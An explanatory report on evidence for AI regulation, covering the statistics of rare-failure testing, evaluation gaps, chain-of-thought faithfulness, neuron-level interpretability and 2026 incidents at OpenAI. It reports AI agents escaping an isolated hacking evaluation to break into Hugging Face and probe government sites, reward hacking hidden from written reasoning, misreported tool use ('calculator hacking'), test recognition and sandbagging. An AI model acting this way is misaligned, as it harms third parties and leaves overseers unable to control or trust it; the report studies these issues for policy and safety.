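These are upper limits. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, but a clean result doesn't show how much lower. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that 2,000 runs of a model typically produce no failure, which leaves a limit of 0.15%. If an old model and a new one both complete 2,000 runs without a failure, their developer can't tell whether the new one is safer.

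The test in the last row might be affordable for a chatbot. If each reply cost a cent to generate and check, three billion replies would cost $30 million. If each trial were an agent task costing $10, the same number of trials would cost $30 billion.

Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough to rule out common harms but several orders of magnitude too small to rule out rare, catastrophic ones. For example, 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm that occurs once in 100 uses.

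Testers can learn more from each trial by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose 1,000 of a billion uses are attempts to make a weapon. If 10,000 trials of such attempts all fail, the expected number of successes among the 1,000 is at most 0.3. The same number of clean trials sampled from all uses would only limit the expected number of harmful uses to 300,000. Skilled attackers also produce stronger evidence than a fixed list of questions. Kaur imagines a team that would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. If each fixed prompt had a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing harm from a dangerous model and half that chance with a safe one, about 4,400 prompts would have to produce no harm to provide as much evidence. However, if the team could break safe models just as easily as dangerous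 ones, its failure would provide no evidence.

Testers can also extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a bad answer, even when that probability was tiny, and used the riskiest queries to predict the risk across many more. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. The method assumes that later users send the same kinds of query as the testers, so it offers little protection against attackers who change their approach.

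### When the same question gets different answers

The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to be independent. Asking 100 questions 100 times each provides weaker evidence than asking 10,000 different questions, because failures cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test in which several models answered each prompt three times. There were no failures in 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, and a small number of prompts caused most of the failures. A test without those prompts would have made the models look much safer than they were. Even for a single prompt, three answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

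*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested how consistently 18 models answer 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in groups of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly every time in four tries. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

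Part of this drop is arithmetic, since even a model that was right 99% of the time would get 16 independent answers in a row right only 85% of the time. The questions were also harder for AI than ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. People who tried the original question in each group were right 91% of the time, so the best models beat a typical person on a single try. But consistency matters more than a high average when an automated process repeats a task thousands of times.

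A small change in a question's wording or layout can greatly change test results. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 failures in 324 attempts. A tester who chose one of those three would have missed the problem. Rephrasing a harmful request can also get past a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

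Companies don't always publish enough for outsiders to do these calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reports of zero or near-zero failures. One OpenAI result came from repeating a single task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each. Neither number can be used as *n* in the formula. Some reports gave a rate of 0% without the number of trials, so readers can't tell whether there were 20 or 20,000.

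A regulator would also have to decide what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers. Another produced almost no gibberish but did not refuse in 14.1% of cases. Which model looks more reliable depends on whether gibberish counts as a failure.

### Do tests resemble real use?

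Even a billion independent trials would be misleading if the tests differed from what people do with the model. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. When papers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Only 16% of papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and only 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

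Most of these benchmarks came from academic research and were never meant to be used to decide whether a company could release a model. Government testers can design better ones. But the review suggests a law requiring "state-of-the-art benchmarks" would not guarantee much.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real behaviour the "evaluation gap". Their report describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to sound warmer. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, so an official who relied on those scores would have approved the worse versions.

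The best attempt to close this gap uses real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, the OpenAI researchers checked their predictions by running the same grader on its conversations with users. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

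When a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. A common safety test uses prompts chosen because they caused trouble before. OpenAI had comparable results from such prompts only for disallowed content, such as sexual material. In those categories, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time and the prompts only 54%. The simulation was less accurate at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

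The largest error concerned a fault the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had searched for information. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

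Outside testers can't easily copy the method, because only developers have that many recent conversations. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a common fault is getting worse. Agents are harder to simulate, because an untested agent that acts on live systems can cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

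Real conversations also contain fewer signs that a test is under way. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, including some from tests like those in OpenAI's system cards, the documents it publishes about a new model's testing. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had seen models deliberately underperform only when researchers told them to. Still, good behaviour in a test is less reassuring when the model can easily tell that it is being tested.

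### Why testing has to continue after release

Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 uses. A test with 10,000 trials would miss it about 90% of the time. A service used ten million times a day would produce about 100 cases on its first day, and if users or automated monitors noticed even a tenth of them, the developer would have ten examples to investigate. Monitoring a popular product after deployment is therefore much more likely to catch rare faults than any affordable test.

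The disadvantage is that those cases happen to real people. A developer can reduce the number of cases by releasing the model gradually. If only 1% of users had access at first, the fault would appear about once a day. The developer would take longer to notice it, but fewer people would suffer from it.

Medicine has long combined the two. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators use the 3/*n* rule to set an upper limit on the likely risk of a side effect that never appeared in a trial, including when the first reports arrive after the drug is on sale. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions when a trial reports no harm, namely how thoroughly anyone looked for it, and how many patients were followed and for how long. Both questions apply to AI. A report of no incidents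 from a company with millions of users is reassuring only if the company had a good way of finding them.

Monitoring can also improve the tests. Williams and colleagues recommend that developers publish expected failure rates before a release and compare them with the actual rates afterwards. A regulator that collected these comparisons for several years would know which developers' tests to trust. But a record of ordinary faults would not show how well the tests predict a kind of disaster that has never happened, and monitoring is of little use if the first failure it detects is a disaster.

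### A test gate compared with a ban

A simple formula shows how good a test has to be. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let *p* be the chance that a new model is dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and *a* the share of safe models that it passes. *B* is the benefit of releasing a safe model and *H* the harm from releasing a dangerous one. A ban produces neither, so a rule that lets a model out only if it passes the test (a "test gate") beats a ban when

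(1 − *p*)*aB* > *p*(1 − *s*)*H*

If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a test that passes 95% of the safe models and catches 90% of the dangerous ones would let through about 940 safe models and one dangerous one. The ban is better only if that one model does more harm than the 940 safe models do good. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, five get through, and the ban is better if each does more than about 188 times as much harm as a safe model does good.

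This table shows how large *H* can be, as a multiple of *B*, before a ban becomes the better choice:

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Test catches 50% | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 188 | 940 | 9,405 |
| 10% | 17 | 86 | 855 |

The same approach can be used to compare a test gate with no rule. If 1% of models are dangerous and the test catches 90% of them, then out of every 1,000 models the gate blocks nine dangerous ones and about 50 safe ones. This is better than no rule if a dangerous model does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Testing is the best of the three policies when that ratio is between 5.5 and 940. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, the range shrinks to between 10 and 188.

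For a chatbot that sometimes gives bad financial advice, *H* is probably well below these limits, so a ban would be a poor choice. The dispute is about much more powerful systems. The MIRI researchers would put *H* at the extinction of humanity and *s* close to zero, since they expect a superintelligence to see through the test. A supporter of licensing might accept the formula but expect *s* to be high for the models companies are building now.

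Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. To measure it, testers need models they already know are dangerous. They can plant faults in an ordinary model and count how many a separate team finds, but this measures only how well the team detects similar faults. For systems more capable than any that exist, testers have no examples to practise on.

### Why irreversible harm changes the answer

The formula compares averages, which makes sense if society can recover from a bad release. If 1% of models are dangerous and the test catches 90% of them, each new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous and getting through. Over 1,000 models, the chance that at least one dangerous model gets through is 63%. If the harm can be repaired, the benefits of the other models may far outweigh it.

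But if the first such release caused human extinction, there would be no benefits from later models. A disaster early in the series would destroy nearly all of the 940 expected benefits. That loss alone would bring *H* close to the break-even point in the table, and including the deaths would push *H* far beyond it.

Monitoring also matters less if the harm is irreversible, because the test is then the last chance to prevent it. With an ordinary fault, *H* is small partly because the developer can withdraw the model after a few cases.

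A ban can also do lasting harm, because people may die of diseases that a better model would have helped to cure. A moratorium has an advantage over a permanent ban here. If it ends in ten years with the technology made safe, society loses only the benefits of having the models sooner. This makes *B* smaller and strengthens the case for waiting.

The formula overstates how well both policies work. It treats a ban as perfectly enforced, and it leaves out harm during training or internal use, which a test just before public release cannot prevent.

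### What tests have already caught

Advocates of testing can reply that tests have helped companies improve their safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute works with leading developers to find weaknesses in their safeguards so the companies can correct them. It attributes the increase from 10 minutes to more than seven hours partly to companies' greater efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks. Experts could still break through the later model's safeguards, but the institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

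Tests have also changed how companies release models. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A regulator could likewise require stronger precautions when a test is inconclusive, which would make much better use of imperfect tests than allowing the release of every model that hadn't clearly failed.

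Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI noticed it only after the release. Williams and colleagues later applied their method to that release and found that it would have revealed the fault beforehand. But the fault was fairly common, and they acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

Supporters of a ban need tests as well. Inspectors would need them to enforce the Sanders bill's ban on precursor traits, such as the ability to hack into computers. Capability tests suit this purpose fairly well, because it is easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't. It would be harder to produce the evidence needed to end a moratorium. The *Statement on Superintelligence* requires a scientific consensus on safety, so the moratorium would never end if no test could convince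 scientists.

The MIRI researchers could answer that evidence of safety should come mainly from understanding how a system works, with tests only to confirm it. An engineer who understands a bridge can declare it safe without waiting for a billion lorries to cross it. Researchers are still far from understanding AI systems this well. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output, and that the techniques for looking inside a model can be misleading.

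## Do explanations describe what the system really did?

A company that has to explain an AI decision may give a clear, plausible account that is wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. It matters legally because the EU's top court wants people to learn which procedure a company "actually applied" to their data. A company that uses a simple scoring formula can meet that standard exactly. For large neural networks, researchers have repeatedly found explanations that failed to meet it.

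### Heat maps of models that had learned nothing

Many early explanations of neural networks were saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the parts of an image that supposedly most influenced the model's output. On a chest X-ray, for example, a doctor might see a bright patch over one lung. Developers often judged these maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a stricter test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the model had learned remained. If a map depends on what the model learned, it should change a great deal during this process.

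Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, failed the test because they produced almost the same maps throughout. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. With some methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after the calculation no longer distinguished pixels that counted for the answer from pixels that counted against it. Such an outline looks like an explanation because people also look at the bird. Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods to an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in any picture without using a trained model.

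Researchers later disputed the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that Guided Backpropagation passed a reformulated version, and that other researchers had found common measures of faithfulness unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several newer techniques can still produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard statistics indicated that a dead salmon's brain responded to photographs of people.

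### Why correct methods can give different reasons

Credit and hiring models usually work with a table of facts about a person, which is easier to analyse than an image. But the standard tools for explaining these models often disagree about which facts mattered most. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues found frequent disagreement among six methods when they compared them on data that included criminal records and loan applications. The data scientists they questioned mostly settled such conflicts by rules of thumb.

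Some of this disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose a lender deducts 6 points from applicants who have both missed a payment and recently moved house, and nothing from anyone else. For an applicant who has done both, removing either fact would restore all 6 points, so a method that removes one fact at a time assigns 6 points to each. A method that starts with neither fact and adds one at a time, on its own, assigns 0 to each. The Shapley method, which averages each fact's effect over every order in which the facts could be added, assigns 3 to each. All three calculations are correct, and the lender could choose the one that suited it. The three methods agree on the earlier loan formula, which simply adds up income and debt, as long as they use the same reference applicant.

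A dishonest company could also design a model to produce misleading explanations. Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, explain a decision by feeding the model many altered versions of a person's data, many of which don't resemble any real person. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that recognised these artificial records. It judged real people by their race and the artificial records by harmless information, so the explanations largely left out race. A regulator would have missed the discrimination by reading only the explanations, but would have found it by running the model on pairs of realistic records that differed only in race.

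### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If that text faithfully described how the model reached its answer, companies could easily explain every output. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

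*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and another was an answer key hidden in the formatting. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of 35,856 runs. Another language model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and was not consistently higher for bigger models.

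The type of hint mattered, and so did the judge. Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and the panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the formatting | 69.9% | 60.4% |
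| What the automated grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

A law that required "faithful reasoning" would therefore need to specify how to measure it, since a model could pass under one method and fail under the other. The result in the first row is a problem for appeals, because a model that reviews a refused application will often see the original decision. According to the single judge, the reasoning mentioned the pull of an earlier answer less often than any other influence.

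A customer normally sees the final answer but not the reasoning before it. A rough keyword search found an acknowledgement of the influence in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found one in 93% of the reasoning texts and none of the answers. An auditor who can read the stored reasoning may therefore learn about an influence that would be missing from a letter based on the final answer.

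Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to Young. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they exploited it more often but mentioned it in less than 2% of cases. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was much higher, 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient or the model had changed since. None of these models is at the frontier any more, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest ones. In both experiments, though, models often gave fluent explanations that omitted the hint that had changed their answer.

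### Is an incomplete account a false one?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with inaccurate ones. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, and a few paragraphs have to leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the hint can still describe steps that the answer depended on.

The researchers tested whether reasoning that had failed the hint test still affected the answer by replacing it with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in 60% in one of them. They also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10%. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 25%. Removing the hint and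 inserting the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it gives 30%. The hint then has a direct effect of 15 percentage points and an effect of 20 points through the reasoning, even though the reasoning never mentions it. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect through the reasoning was clearly above zero in every combination of small model and question set they tried.

Asking again sometimes helped. With 16 attempts, one small model had roughly a 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once, while two others stayed below 50%. When the formatting contained an answer key, more attempts made almost no difference in the small models.

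Engineers have good reason to keep reading what models write, because even incomplete reasoning can reveal a problem. But it is less helpful to a refused applicant. If the missing factor changed the outcome, the applicant never learns the fact they most needed to contest, like the resident whose letter didn't mention the deduction for living in a poor district. A company that generated 16 explanations could also send the one that makes it look best.

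### When training penalises the wrong words

If models sometimes write down what they are doing wrong, a developer may be tempted to train them to stop writing it down. Google did this by accident. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, separate from any product, that penalized reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut, such as making a program pass its tests without doing its job. The penalty also affected the model's written reasoning.

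Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, an inspector who read only the reasoning would count about 89 at first and 80 later, and might report that the model had improved.

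Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

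A badly designed explanation duty could create the same pressure. Suppose a regulator fined lenders whenever a model's stated reasons mentioned an applicant's age. Developers could avoid the fine by stopping the model from using age, which may be hard because other facts, such as years of employment, reveal it. They could also train the model not to mention age, which is easy and would destroy the regulator's evidence. A regulator would do better to penalise discrimination found by testing the model's decisions, and to use the stated reasons as clues about where to test. It could also forbid developers to train models on whether their reasoning looks acceptable. Even that would not guarantee that the reasoning describes what the model did, since the models in Anthropic's experiment rarely mentioned the hints that training had rewarded them for using.

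### Reading individual neurons

Researchers can examine a model's computation directly instead of relying on the model's own account of it. Much of that computation takes place in neurons, small units that each turn many inputs into a single number. For years most researchers thought neurons were poor units to study, because one neuron often responded to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixed concepts, and studied that instead.

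Several groups challenged this view in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described as compactly with its neurons as with the learned substitutes. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

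Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on another open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity at each step raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of what each neuron responded to. Using only the description, another model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

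*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, provides similar evidence. It examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

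In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that examining neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so these methods may not be enough for a developer that Sanders's bill would require to remove dangerous capabilities. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained to detect it.

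Explaining one refused loan to a court is much harder. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous post about 23 open models, reports that Goodfire's test left 320 of 4,096 neurons active in each layer for each token. In a model with 40 such layers, that would be 12,800 neurons per token, or 6.4 million activations over a 500-token assessment of an applicant. Somebody would have to decide which of them to show the judge. This may be worse in larger models. inneratom-ai found that the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest, but about 20 times as many for each token.

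The good results are also averages. Error may rise by only 2.9% across millions of words, but a close decision could still have depended on one of the neurons the researchers switched off. Distinguishing a passage from random text is also easier than determining whether a neuron responded to a missed payment or a late one. An American federal judge deciding whether to admit scientific testimony can ask for the method's known error rate, but nobody has established one for a claim such as "the model refused this applicant because of her debt". Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against alternatives and state how uncertain it is, which is roughly what a court would need.

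### Do explanations help the people who read them?

Readers can treat an explanation as a sign that the answer is right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or its explanation was inconsistent. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues also found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice, whether or not it was correct.

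Professionals can be misled too. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 457 American clinicians tried to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps on the chest X-rays. The researchers also built biased models, one of which tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Advice from biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So the heat maps, some of which highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, did little to protect patients from a bad model.

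Making a model simple enough to read doesn't ensure that people will catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people used a model to estimate apartment prices. People who could see a formula with only two factors were better at predicting the model's estimates. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much to take in. Rudin's case for interpretable models rests largely on experts being able to check them, so this finding doesn't refute it, but it is a reason to doubt that a busy loan officer would catch errors by looking at the formula.

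In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues report five experiments with 731 people, who solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations led participants to accept fewer wrong answers when checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. An applicant can easily check a letter that says "we recorded a debt of €10,000" against a bank statement, but can't check a list of percentage contributions that way.

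Most participants in these studies had a role like that of a loan officer who receives advice, or of the human reviewer that Colorado's law provides for. The results therefore give reason to doubt that a person who is shown an explanation is an adequate safeguard. They are weaker evidence about refused applicants, who have a strong reason to look for mistakes.

### What companies can explain now

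People also give inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. They praised its quality, and none mentioned its position. Courts still accept written reasons from officials, partly because a judge can ask whether those reasons justify the decision, however the official reached it. An organisation that uses AI can meet a duty to give such reasons if an employee checks the facts and writes reasons that would support the decision without the model's advice.

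An auditor can run the same AI model again with one fact changed, which isn't possible with the shopper, and can do so without understanding how the model works inside. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 varied CVs to a language model twice, once under each of two names, and it recommends interviews for 52% of them under one name and 46% under the other. If the name made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred audits. But auditors find only the influences they think to test.

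| What a law might require | Can companies do it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The main reasons for a score from a simple formula | Yes, exactly | Someone must fix the reference applicant in advance |
| A change that would have reversed a complex scoring model's decision | Yes, by running the model again | The company chooses which change to mention |
| The main reasons behind a complex scoring model's decision | Only approximately | Standard methods can disagree |
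| Logs of the data, model version, settings and output | Yes | The model must remain available for a rerun |
| Evidence of whether a given fact sways a language model's advice | Yes, on average | It takes many runs and covers only the facts tested |
| A reliably true account of why a language model gave one answer | No | Its written reasoning can omit the decisive influence |

Logging costs the least of these items and supports most of the others, but the logs have to be detailed. If a lender uses a model hosted by another company and that provider replaces the model a month later, nobody can rerun a loan decision made with the old version. A law could require the lender to use a fixed version and the provider to keep that version for as long as applicants can appeal.

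A lender can also avoid the situation in the last row by using the language model only to extract an applicant's income and debt from payslips and bank statements. The applicant could confirm both figures, and the lender could then apply a published formula to make the decision. Nobody would know exactly how the model had extracted the figures, but the applicant could check whether they were correct.

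## Can the harm come before the release?

A powerful model can do damage before its release, while its developer is still training, testing or using it in-house. Supporters of a ban expect the most dangerous systems to do their harm at this stage, so they want to stop the training. A required check before public release works only if the company can contain the model until then. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 gave reason to doubt that companies can.

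### The July break-in

In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. The models were supposed to work in isolation, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, according to OpenAI (2026). Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 700 agents took part directly over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged some 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), which cites a review by the evaluation group METR.

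OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Some agents refused to join in, reasoning that the attack was unethical, but the others continued, and the attack did not improve their scores.

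A release gate would not have applied to the model mainly responsible, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The danger came from a safety test in which the company left off many of the safeguards it gives customers, to measure the models' full hacking ability. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tasks. The UK AI Security Institute had the same problem that month, when models it was testing acted against real targets.

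In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious this was. Agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI's own alarm came eight days later, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the break-in and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety.

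The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run that should have had no live internet access reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. It admitted that it had written its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, on the assumption that the model could not get online.

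That same week OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites during the summer, for example by reposting public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the commission said the agents had accessed nothing confidential, and that the Department of Education found no evidence of an effect on its website. When asked about AI safety, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

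Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with the internet blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its strongest models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* can then halt a model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release.

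A 35-second stop would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack. Earlier detection matters more. OpenAI says the monitors it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, its investigators had improved those monitors with hindsight, so this is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of incident.

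### A gap in the rules for internal use

Most of these changes were OpenAI's own decision. The EU AI Act exempts research before a product reaches the market, and California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risks from internal use but no approval. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under both laws, applies the company's risk procedures to released models but only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* is stricter and requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical level, even if nobody plans to release it. But OpenAI can change this policy, and said in August that it was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

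Fortune (2026) reported that after the break-in, a former OpenAI board member asked for more information about how companies use their own AI, "not just testing before they release products". The question became more urgent in November, when more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely (Mills, 2026). These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some employees think engineers can solve the problem, while others want to stop training new models.

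The sources were anonymous, and it is unclear how many of the companies' thousands of employees agree with them. Still, neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under a law that requires testing only before release, a company that did this would never have to submit its most dangerous model for testing. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Axios: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

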